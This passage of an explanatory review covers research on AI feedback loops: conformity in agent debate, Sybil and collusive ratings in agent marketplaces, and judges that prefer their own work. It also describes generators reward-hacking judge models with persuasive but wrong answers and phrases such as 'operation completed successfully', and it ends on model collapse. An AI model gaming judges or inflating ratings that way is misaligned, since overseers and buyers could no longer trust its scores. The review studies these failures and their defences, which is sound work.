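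The two preprints agree more closely on remedies. In both, the remedy made models less likely to change their answers but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Qu and colleagues asked the models to reflect before giving a final answer. The models then abandoned 41.2% of their right answers when a unanimous group was wrong, down from 63.9%, but they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers when a unanimous group was right (33.4%, down from 52.7%). Hao and colleagues gave the agents most likely to follow others a prompt that encouraged independence. It reduced both good and bad changes, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

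Labels such as "team leader" have a similar weakness. When Qu and colleagues raised the number of labelled peers from one to five, the rate at which models moved towards those peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points if the answer was right and 28 if it was wrong.

### When debate beats a vote

Debate usually takes more computation than a simple vote, so a fair comparison gives the voters the same amount. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures conformity against an independent vote with equal computation, and counts unanimous errors separately from accuracy.

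*Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, a preprint by Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), compares debate with a vote among six samples from one model on 200 maths problems with two possible answers. The two methods used about the same number of tokens.

| Model | Vote of six samples | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 59.8% |

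Debate did clearly better with one model and worse with another. On a test of common misconceptions, it beat the six-sample vote by 3 to 4 percentage points with all three models, but used about 30% to 44% more tokens.

Debate is easier to justify when agents hold different information. In another of Meng's tests, answering a question required combining facts from several passages, and each of three agents read different ones. With Qwen3-4B, a majority vote was right about 73% of the time, no better than one agent. Two refined forms of debate reached 82% and 87%. The weaker one used about twice as many tokens as the vote, but more votes from agents that had not read the necessary passage could not have replaced the debate. A passage that an agent has not read gives it outside evidence, which another copy's opinion on the same text usually does not.

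Giving the models different roles may also help on some subjects. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions, and debate scored 84.2% while a vote scored 82.4%. On school maths, with a different set of roles, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

### Selecting messages

A committee can withhold some of the messages between its agents. To find out which messages help, Meng and colleagues ran the receiving agent once with a message and once with that message removed or scrambled. With Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of messages corrected an answer, 1.20% introduced an error, and the remaining 93% did not change whether the answer was right. With Gemma 3 4B, messages lowered accuracy on average.

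The researchers also recorded the receiver's activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads. Copying the activations from the run with a message into the run without it reproduced more than 96% of the changes in answers on the passage test. Activations from a different message reproduced only 41% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen3-4B, so the changes were largely specific to each message.

They then used 340 questions with known answers to train a small program to predict from these activations which messages would help. Selecting messages this way improved accuracy by 4.4 to 7.2 percentage points over sending both available messages. The program beat a simpler selector by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, so most of the gain may come from selecting messages at all rather than from this method.

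The method's lead over other debate systems is harder to interpret because, in the main version of the passage test, its messages included the source passages, while the competing systems exchanged only responses. The token counts also cover only the text that models generate, although the receiver has to read every combination of messages before the program can choose one. To use the method, an operator would need access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers.

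### How much each remedy gains

The rows of the next table come from different tests and models, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Compared with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first answers and a vote | one agent | +1.1 points (GPT-4o), +4.9 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Private reconsideration before the vote | a vote on first answers | +1.1 points (GPT-4o) |
| Message selection | sending both messages | +4.4 to +7.2 points |
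| Diversity-weighted votes | an ordinary vote of five samples | +3 points in one run, 0 in the next |
| Different models | copies of one model | not measured |

The protocol in *Representational Collapse* weights each agent's vote by 1 minus its average similarity to the other agents, so unusual reasoning counts for more. Agents also read extracts from one another's reasoning before giving their final answers. Accuracy varied by 1 to 3 points between runs of the same method, which is enough to explain the protocol's gain.

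The weights could hardly have produced a gain in any case. With three agents, if $s$ is the similarity between two that agree, the third agent's weight minus their combined weight is

$$s-1,$$

which is never above zero. The third agent can therefore never outvote the other two, however unusual its reasoning, and the weights matter only when all three give different answers. The preprint's abstract attributes more of the effect to the shared extracts, while its main text credits the weighting. The difference between the versions with and without extracts was a single point, which is too small to settle the matter.

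Mixing models from different developers is the most direct way to lower the correlation between errors, but the studies by Choi, Hao and Meng each built their committees from copies of one model. Choi and colleagues call their role-playing agents heterogeneous, but a role prompt does not change a model's training. Adding a weaker model to a committee lowers the average accuracy of the voters, and mixing models may reduce the correlation less than an operator expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the more accurate models are, the more their mistakes tend to overlap.

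## Agents that rate each other in open markets

A single operator usually runs all the members of a debating committee. In an open market, AI agents with different owners hire one another for small jobs, and a good rating brings an agent more work. If the marketplace also gives well-rated agents more weight as raters, their endorsements can build on one another. Take a translation agent and a proofreading agent:

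1. The translator hires the proofreader and rates it 95 out of 100.
2. The marketplace raises the proofreader's reputation and, with it, the weight of every rating the proofreader gives.
3. The proofreader hires the translator and rates it 95, which now counts for more than it would have a week earlier.
4. Both agents move up the list that strangers use to decide whom to hire.

The marketplace receives the same two ratings of 95 whatever the reason for them. Both agents may do good work, their owners may have agreed to swap high ratings, or one person may own both agents. Their software may also be inflating the ratings without anyone having planned it, as it did for the two agents with a single checked job between them.

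The right remedy depends on the cause. Closing the accounts stops a fraud. Unplanned inflation will recur with the next pair of agents unless someone changes the software, and an honest pair should keep its ratings. Scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, so an operator also has to check who funded the accounts, whether the jobs took place, and whether the ratings keep rising when the work stops.

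### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents can list themselves and receive feedback. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and can add to for a fee. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but the registry checks only the account's address, so an owner can post a rating from a new account. Security researchers call accounts that look independent but belong to the same person Sybil identities.

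In the preprint *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback on three blockchains from 29 January 2026, when the registries began to launch, to 13 May. To find coordinated reviewers, they traced the account that first funded each reviewer and flagged reviewers whose funding trails led back to the same account, on one blockchain or across several. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so another account usually has to send it some first.

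| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row counts agents that lose all their feedback when the flagged reviews are removed. They are not necessarily bad, but the registry then gives buyers no reason to trust or avoid them. Ethereum's share is much lower because its flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the total.

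For agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum, but raised them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Flagged reviewers therefore did not always promote the agents they rated. Some may have been programs that posted ratings in bulk.

Influence over a score is also very cheap. The registry's summary function returns a plain average of the ratings from whichever reviewers the user selects, although the standard warns against including everyone. The ratings themselves have almost no upper or lower limit. To move an average of $m$ over $n$ ratings to a target $\tau$, an attacker needs a single rating of

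$$(n+1)\tau-nm.$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but on each blockchain the median agent would still need only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. The median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

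### How reliable the flags are

The preprint's abstract says the flagged reviewers show "coordinated Sybil behavior", while the main text calls the groups "candidate" campaigns. The main text's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because accounts with the same funder do not necessarily have the same owner. A cryptocurrency exchange can send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one account. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but this does not exclude the ordinary accounts that exchanges often pay from. A platform that sets up accounts for its users could cause the same false alarm.

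On Base, 770 pieces of feedback came with a proof of payment, and the researchers could trace the payment code in 669 of them to a real transaction. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback with proof of payment, the same share as for feedback without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless because nobody verifies them. But the flag may instead be catching paying customers who happen to share a funder. Colluders could also have paid each other, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

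The behaviour of particular groups is more convincing evidence of coordination. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of them were exactly 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Independent customers are very unlikely to behave in either of these ways. The main rule would not have linked the Base accounts because their money came through a contract, so the rule can miss coordinated groups as well as flag innocent ones.

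The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt. They are also a poor measure of unplanned loops, because two agents with different owners and funders could inflate each other's ratings without being flagged. Even the unflagged feedback has little outside evidence to support it, since between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task.

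### Ranking methods that limit a closed group

A marketplace can reduce the value of mutual endorsement without deciding who is colluding. PageRank, which Google's founders developed for web pages, treats each link as an endorsement and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. In a network of $N$ nodes, the score of node $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j\to i}\frac{r_j}{L_j},$$

where the sum covers the nodes $j$ that link to $i$, and $L_j$ is the number of links that $j$ gives out. The damping factor $d$ is usually 0.85. Every node receives a small baseline of $0.15/N$, which is the whole score of a node that nobody links to.

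Suppose $m$ agents link only to one another, and nobody else links to them. Their total score $S$ consists of $m$ baselines plus 85% of the total they pass round among themselves:

$$S=\frac{0.15\,m}{N}+0.85\,S,\qquad\text{so}\qquad S=\frac{m}{N}.$$

The members' average score is $1/N$, about 6.7 times the score of a node nobody links to. This ratio is the multiplier $1/(1-g)$ from the simplest loop, with a gain of $g = 0.85$. If every node in the network has at least one link, $1/N$ is also the network's average score, so mutual links alone raise a closed group only to that average.

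However, that limit applies to the group's average, and a group can concentrate its score on one member. If 100 fake agents each exchange links with one real agent, and nobody else links to any of them, the real agent scores about 310 times as much as an agent nobody links to. Each new identity adds its own baseline score, so an attacker who can easily create identities can raise the favoured agent's score further.

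EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, closes this gap by giving the baseline only to a few nodes the operator trusts in advance. A closed group that nobody outside trusts then scores zero, however many identities it contains. If an outsider endorses a member, the group can keep passing that score among its members, and with the same damping its total score settles at 5.7 times whatever score outsiders pass to it. The operator also has to choose the trusted nodes well, since all the trust in the system starts from them.

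The preprint *AgentValve*, by Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), describes a payment approval system in which a group of agents can't gain more trust from outsiders by circulating trust among its own members. Each agent limits how much value it will trust another agent with, and a payment goes through only if the limits along the route from buyer to seller can cover it. In the paper's example, honest agents have two links into an attacker's group, each with a limit of 10. The attacker can create more identities and raise the limits between them to 1,000, but every payment from outside still has to cross one of the two links, so the honest agents can have no more than 20 at risk at any one time.

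The limit on a buyer's exposure follows from the method's design and does not depend on detecting dishonest agents. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with up to 10,000 fake identities, and exposure stayed within the limit. The method still needs some honest agents to start from, and it limits how much a buyer can lose but does not show whether a provider is good.

### A threshold for mutual support

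Another approach is to look for pairs of agents that support each other suspiciously often. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, propose a numerical rule for a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. For each pair, the network records $c$, the share of their common rounds in which one agent ranked the other's answer in the top half. If $c_0$ is the share to expect from random ranking, the network multiplies a suspected colluder's weight by

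$$e^{-\lambda\,\max(0,\;c-1.2\,c_0)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, typically 10 to 20. For example, if expected support is 0.20, the threshold is 0.24. Observed support of 0.34 exceeds it by 0.10, so a penalty of 10 reduces the weight to $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A penalty of 20 would reduce it to about 14%.

The 0.20 makes the arithmetic easy, but it could not occur in Fortytwo. The network's formula gives an expected support of $N/(2(N-1))$ among $N$ agents, which is always above one half. For the 35 agents in its main tests, expected support is 0.51 and the threshold is 0.62. The formula also counts support in only one direction, so an agent can exceed the threshold without support in return.

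Larin and colleagues did not validate the figure of 1.2. They call it typical, and they did not vary it in the experiments where they removed parts of the system. They report simulations in which collusion was unprofitable when the penalty was above 10 and entry was expensive enough. But the revenue formula behind this analysis applies the penalty to all support, without any threshold, so the analysis does not test whether 1.2 is the right threshold.

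The rule can penalize honest, expert raters. If one medical model's answers belong in the top half 90% of the time, an accurate rater will put them there 90% of the time, which is 0.28 above the threshold for 35 agents. With a penalty of 10, that rater's weight falls to about 6%, while a rater that ranks answers at random would normally not be penalized. Comparing each rater's support for a model with other raters' support for the same model would avoid this problem, as long as colluders are not the majority.

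Chance can also trigger the rule when two agents have met only a few times. After 20 rounds together, about 16% of agents that rank at random would exceed the threshold, most of them only slightly. After 200 rounds, about 0.2% would.

The network's reputation system has its own feedback loop. An agent gains reputation when its rankings match the final consensus, and agents with more reputation have more influence on that consensus. An agent that is right when the others are wrong therefore loses influence. The system gets some outside evidence from tests, which new agents must pass and agents whose reputation falls too low must retake. On a set of difficult science questions, the full system scored 84.9%, compared with 83.2% without the reputation weights. The loop did no visible damage there, but those questions have checkable answers, so the result may not apply to questions that don't.

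### Ratings backed by payments

A fake customer can post a rating almost for free but has to spend real money to buy from an honest business. In the preprint *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore rate providers from payment records alone. They did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar that agents use for most of these payments.

The method starts from providers that a buyer has already paid. Suppose the buyer has spent $4 at a weather service. Another customer has spent $8 there and $8 at a map service that the buyer has never tried. In the simplest version, the map service's rating for this buyer is the smallest payment on the route from the buyer to the map service, which is $4. If the map service belongs to an attacker, its fake customers can pay it as much as they like, because the attacker gets the money back. But they also have to pay the weather service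 to create a route from the buyer, and the attacker doesn't get that money back.

Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends $m$ dollars at the buyer's existing providers can earn a rating of at most $m$, however many fake identities they use. They tested several versions of the method on 813 buyers who later paid a new provider. The table shows how often each version had ranked that provider first, and what it would cost an attacker to take first place on every buyer's list. Co-users are customers who share a provider with the buyer.

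| Ranking by | Correct first choice | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Spending by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 |
| Best version of Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting co-users and 23 times as expensive to attack. The cost in the first row is misleading, because an attacker could reach the top ten by that method for only $848. Anduin protects a single large buyer less well. An attacker could take first place on the list of the biggest spender, who had paid out $12,612, for $291.

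The proof assumes the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by selling the buyer one cheap but genuine service, perhaps for a cent. Fake customers could then pay that service, and the attacker would lose only the transaction fees. New buyers have no payment history to start from, and new providers have no rating until another customer links them to the buyer.

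Payments also include purchases that buyers may later regret. The test counted a ranking as correct if it predicted the next purchase, regardless of the service's quality. Once buyers choose by the ratings, their payments will partly reflect those ratings, so a popular provider could stay ahead without collusion, much like the songs with high recommendation counts.

### Ratings weighted by competence

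*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes ranking agents by their results as well as by how often they are used. Agents would regularly report how often they called each other agent, how many calls succeeded, and how much time, money and risk the calls involved. The marketplace would then build one PageRank-style network from usage and another from competence, and combine the scores from the two. In the paper's simulations, the combined ranking did better than usage or competence alone and resisted manipulation by fake identities.

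Such a ranking could separate a good provider from a popular one, which payments cannot do. But the caller reports the results, so two colluding agents can report perfect work. The agent that received the calls may confirm how many there were, but this doesn't help if that agent is colluding. Krishanamachari and Rajesh therefore suggest auditing a random 1–5% of reports in each period. A group that files 100 false reports has a 37% chance of avoiding every audit at the 1% rate and a 0.6% chance at the 5% rate. Audits must also recognise false reports, and checking that a call took place is much easier than checking whether the answer was good.

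Anduin does not depend on honest reporting, but it provides little information about quality. A competence ranking could provide more, but somebody has to verify the reports it is based on. A marketplace could use payments to decide whose reports count and audits to check whether those reports are accurate, although neither team tested this combination.

### How well AI agents judge their peers

Peer ratings can be informative when the raters have no money at stake. In the preprint *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10. The judges saw the answers in random order, without the models' names or one another's grades.

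To check the grades against known answers, the researchers repeated the grading on two existing tests. On 264 questions about common misconceptions, the models' average peer grades correlated with their accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for the grades they gave themselves. On 611 maths problems, the correlation for peer grades was 0.873. The first two figures are imprecise because there were only 12 models, and their 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.69 to 0.97 for peer grades and from −0.05 to 0.85 for self-grades.

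Revealing the models' names also raised some grades and lowered others. When the answers were in a fixed order, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did with random order. Most models graded their own answers more generously than their peers did, so Margalit and colleagues left self-grades out of the ranking. The average correlation between two judges' grades was 0.609, but judges could also agree because they made the same mistakes.

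None of the models gained anything from a high grade, so the experiment does not show how they would behave in a market. It also removed the two main routes for mutual reinforcement, since judges did not know whom they were grading or what others had said. (A developer who trains models on such grades creates a different loop.)

In the preprint *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had agents answer a question, read the views of six named peers and answer again. Six judge models, which are language models that score other models' outputs, then rated each final answer twice, once on its own and once with the peers' views beside it. Seeing those views changed the ratings in opposite directions for different judges, so the effect of peer pressure on the agents looked larger with some judges and smaller with others.

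The judges were not very reliable to begin with. When Guerra and colleagues gave them correct answers, they awarded a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could also see the official answer. A judge has more reason to rely on its peers when it can't tell whether an answer is right, so the loop may be stronger on questions with little outside evidence.

These judges saw other agents' answers, but not other judges' ratings of them. Reviewers in a public registry such as ERC-8004 can read the existing scores before adding their own. To measure the effect of seeing earlier scores, an experimenter could show judges the same answer with a high rating, a low rating or no rating attached, and compare the scores they give.

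## Models trained on scores from other models

In a market, a high rating brings an agent more work. In training, a high score changes the model itself. Paying people to rate replies is expensive, so many developers use a judge model instead. The loop has four steps:

1. A generator writes several answers to each question.
2. A judge model scores them, usually without seeing the correct answer.
3. Training makes the generator more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.
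4. The generator's next answers suit the judge a little better, and the judge scores those.

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right. The judge model accepts all 60 correct answers, plus 10 wrong ones that it passes because they end with a neat summary. The generator can raise its score by solving more questions or by adding a neat summary to the other 30 wrong answers. The summaries alone would raise its pass rate from 70% to 100% while its accuracy stayed at 60%. Chatbots trained on human ratings learned to flatter users in much the same way.

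In self-rewarding or self-play training, one model plays both parts. Unless somebody adds checked answers, no outside evidence then enters the loop.

### Do judges prefer their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour output like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a preprint on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. The judges were not told which model wrote each answer, so they probably favoured familiar text without recognising its author. They favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much, so a model from the same family is a poor choice of independent judge.

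Some apparent self-preference is poor judging, because a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to be unsure which answer to prefer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's equally wrong answer. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was negative. On a test of general helpfulness, the difference for Gemma 2 9B was 22.9 points. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

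Labels can also produce self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so the judges had no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made each selection. When selections were labelled, judges scored them higher if the label said they were the judge's own and lower if it said they were another's, regardless of who had made them.

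In self-play, all the candidates come from the same model and training compares them with one another, so a judge's preference for its own writing gives every candidate the same bonus and cancels out. A preference for typical text still affects the comparison, because some candidates are more typical than others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. A judge that prefers predictable text would pick the generator's most typical answers, whether or not they are correct.

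### Errors that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint, measured how self-play affects accuracy. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, judged them itself, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou ran the experiment three times, with two rounds in each run, and checked the answers against a key that the model did not see when answering or judging.

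To keep accuracy low, Zhou suppressed the generator's reasoning. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. To find out whether the judge had become laxer or the answers more persuasive, Zhou gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of 128 questions, the frozen judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The new wrong answers were well laid out and on average shorter than the old ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

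A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers. If $a$ is the generator's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate}-\text{accuracy}=(1-a)f-am\le 1-a.$$

When accuracy was 21%, the gap could be at most 79 points, and it reached 74. When Zhou let the generator reason, accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that test, but there were few of them.

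Judges that played no part in the training also accepted wrong answers as correct. The table shows the share of wrong answers each one accepted on the full test in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

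Using the three-model panel as the training reward did not help. The generator learned to satisfy all three models at once, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, that share rose from 56% to 85%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overstatement did not grow.

With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. It can also occur without training. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding tasks and then picked the ones its own judge rated highest. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true one by 20 points with one program to choose from and by 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

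### Solving the problem before judging

Telling the judge to recompute the answer itself had little effect, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers after self-play. Making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer cut this to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout.

In the strictest version, the judge solved the problem before seeing the candidate answer and accepted it only if the two answers matched. When Zhou used this verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs (the 95% confidence interval allows a true rate of up to 1%). The new reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

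A judge that commits to its own answer first will accept a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake independently. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems on which the candidate is wrong, it can accept at most $1-s$ of the wrong answers. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems as a judge, so the limit was about 7%. The same model solved about 20% as a generator with its reasoning suppressed. The judge therefore had information that the candidates lacked, presumably because it was allowed to reason.

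For a judge that solves only 30% of the problems, the limit is 70%, which is too high to offer much protection. Such a judge will also reject many right answers because they disagree with its own wrong ones. On the coding tasks, committing to an answer first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 59 to 64. A developer whose best model is working at the limit of its ability has no better solver to use as a judge. Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, and a committed judge accepts an error only when it has made the same one. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, so it does not yet work for essays or advice.

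### Small doses of true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also a preprint, trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. They asked the model whether each of its answers was correct and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a comparison run that used the true answers. Unlike Zhou's generator, this one could write out its reasoning, so it had plenty of room for real improvement.

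When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The answers filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or kept repeating the final number. Averaging the scores of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts do not give the number of training steps in this run.

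Showing the judge the true answer for 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy fell slightly but did not collapse.

It would be a mistake to read 1% as a safe dose in general. The result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, and a slight decline might have become a large one in a longer run. A simple calculation also suggests that the dose depends on the task. Suppose a trick raises the reward by $a$ when the judge is on its own and lowers it by $b$ when the judge can see the true answer. The generator cannot tell the two cases apart, so the trick stops paying when the share $p$ of prompts with true answers satisfies

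$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If honest answers already get a "yes" with probability 0.97, a trick that lifts this to 0.99 raises the log-probability by only 0.02. A 1% dose then removes the trick's advantage as long as a judge who can see the true answer says "yes" to it less than about 13% of the time. On harder questions, honest answers might get a "yes" with probability 0.50, and the same trick would raise the log-probability by 0.68. The informed judge's probability of saying "yes" would then have to fall to about 0.1% even with a 10% dose, and to around $10^{-30}$ with a 1% dose, which is not achievable in practice. Tricks can add little to the score of a model that solves nine in ten school maths problems, which may be why so small a dose was nearly enough.

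The same problem occurs in larger systems. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to add phrases like "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions any better. The team then gave the judge's scores 90% of the weight and automatic correctness checks 10%, hid the model's reasoning from the judge, and had the judge compare predictable content exactly. Training was stable after that, but the team made these changes together, so the 10% weight is not a tested threshold either.

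The judge also has to use the reference answer it is given. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed even though the judge had that answer.

### When self-rewarding training can work

Self-rewarding training has produced real gains, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a preprint, offer a theory of why. They define the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. With unlimited data, each round of training then raises every probability to some power $s$ above 1 and rescales:

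$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{s}.$$

The table shows what happens to three possible answers when $s$ is 2.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Round 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Round 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Round 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The log-odds between any two answers double each round, so this is a loop with a gain of 2, and the model's most likely answer becomes even more likely. The probability of A rises from 50% to 98%, which makes the model almost always right on this question if A is correct and almost always wrong if it isn't. As in Choi and colleagues' condition for majority voting, the right answer has to be more likely than any other single answer. When it is, sharpening gives one model roughly the accuracy of a large vote among its own samples.

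The theorem of Fu and colleagues covers the realistic case, in which each round has only $n$ samples. It limits how often the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\text{failure rate}\lesssim\frac{u+v}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad u=c^{-1/2},\qquad v=\sqrt{\kappa_0\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{1-T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting model's probability for its top answer, so $\kappa_0$ is high when these probabilities are low. The guarantee has three main conditions. Training must be able to reach the ideal model. The top answer's probability must stay at or above some minimum $c$ for every prompt in every round. The top answer must also always lead the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$.

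Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds compensate for a poor starting model, since $v$, the only term that contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially. Their definitions make this conclusion much weaker, because the minimum $c$ includes the starting model and $\kappa_0$ therefore cannot exceed $1/c$. This means $v$ never exceeds $u$, so extra rounds can at best halve the limit.

The theorem also doesn't refer to correct answers. "Failure" means a lack of confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong about everything counts as a success. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments above either, because their reward came from the judge's verdict on an answer, not from how likely the model was to write that answer.

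### Model collapse

A model can also be trained on its own output without a judge scoring it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on text from earlier models degrade over successive generations, an effect known as model collapse. Their output gradually reflects the original data less accurately and becomes repetitive, a form of homogenisation.

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose 1% of the first model's texts mention a certain bird, and each new model learns only from 100 texts that the previous one wrote. The first batch has a 37% chance of not mentioning the bird. If it doesn't, no later model can learn about it.

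In a reply the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued for accumulating real and synthetic data instead of replacing the old data each generation. If every generation adds a batch of equal size, the second batch makes up half of the data when it is added, the third makes up a third, and so on. Relative to the variance of the first sample, these batches add at most 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on to the variance of the bird's share. These terms sum to less than 1.65, so the variance stays below 1.65 times that of the first sample, however long the loop runs. With replacement and batches of 100, it would reach about 63 times that of the first sample after 100 generations.

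This assumes that each model reproduces its data faithfully apart from chance, and many do not. Developers often generate text at a "temperature" $T$ below 1, which makes common outputs more common. It raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, as in the self-rewarding example. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a loop that keeps all its old data and adds $\mu$ new human texts for each new synthetic one. Leaving out training errors, the model's output probabilities $\theta$ follow

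$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\tau(\theta)-\theta+\mu(\theta_0-\theta),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the human distribution and $\tau$ is the effect of temperature. Without fresh human data ($\mu=0$), earlier work by the same group showed that such a loop degenerates even though it never discards anything.

The equation gives a threshold for self-amplification when people split evenly between two phrasings. A small lean towards one of them fades only if $1+\mu$ is greater than $1/T$, which means that the human share of new data has to exceed $1-T$. This threshold is 20% at a temperature of 0.8 and 50% at a temperature of 0.5.

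This rule for two phrasings does not extend to many. With 1,000 equally common phrasings, a temperature of 0.8 and new data that is half human, the same equation gives a stable balanced state but also a tipping point. If one phrasing rises from its proper 0.1% to about 1.5% of the output, it keeps growing until it makes up about 37%, even though the share of human data is higher than the two-phrasing rule requires.

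Marchi and colleagues prove that collapse cannot happen above a certain ratio of human to synthetic data, but much lower ratios can also prevent it. For the two phrasings at a temperature of 0.8, their ratio is more than 10 human texts per synthetic one, although the equation itself requires only 0.25. For $n$ equally common outcomes, their ratio is at least $2n^2/T$, or 2.5 million to one for the 1,000 phrasings, which is too high for any developer to use as a target. Because the ratio needed for the guarantee rises with the number of possible outputs, a percentage found on a small problem may be too low for a large one.

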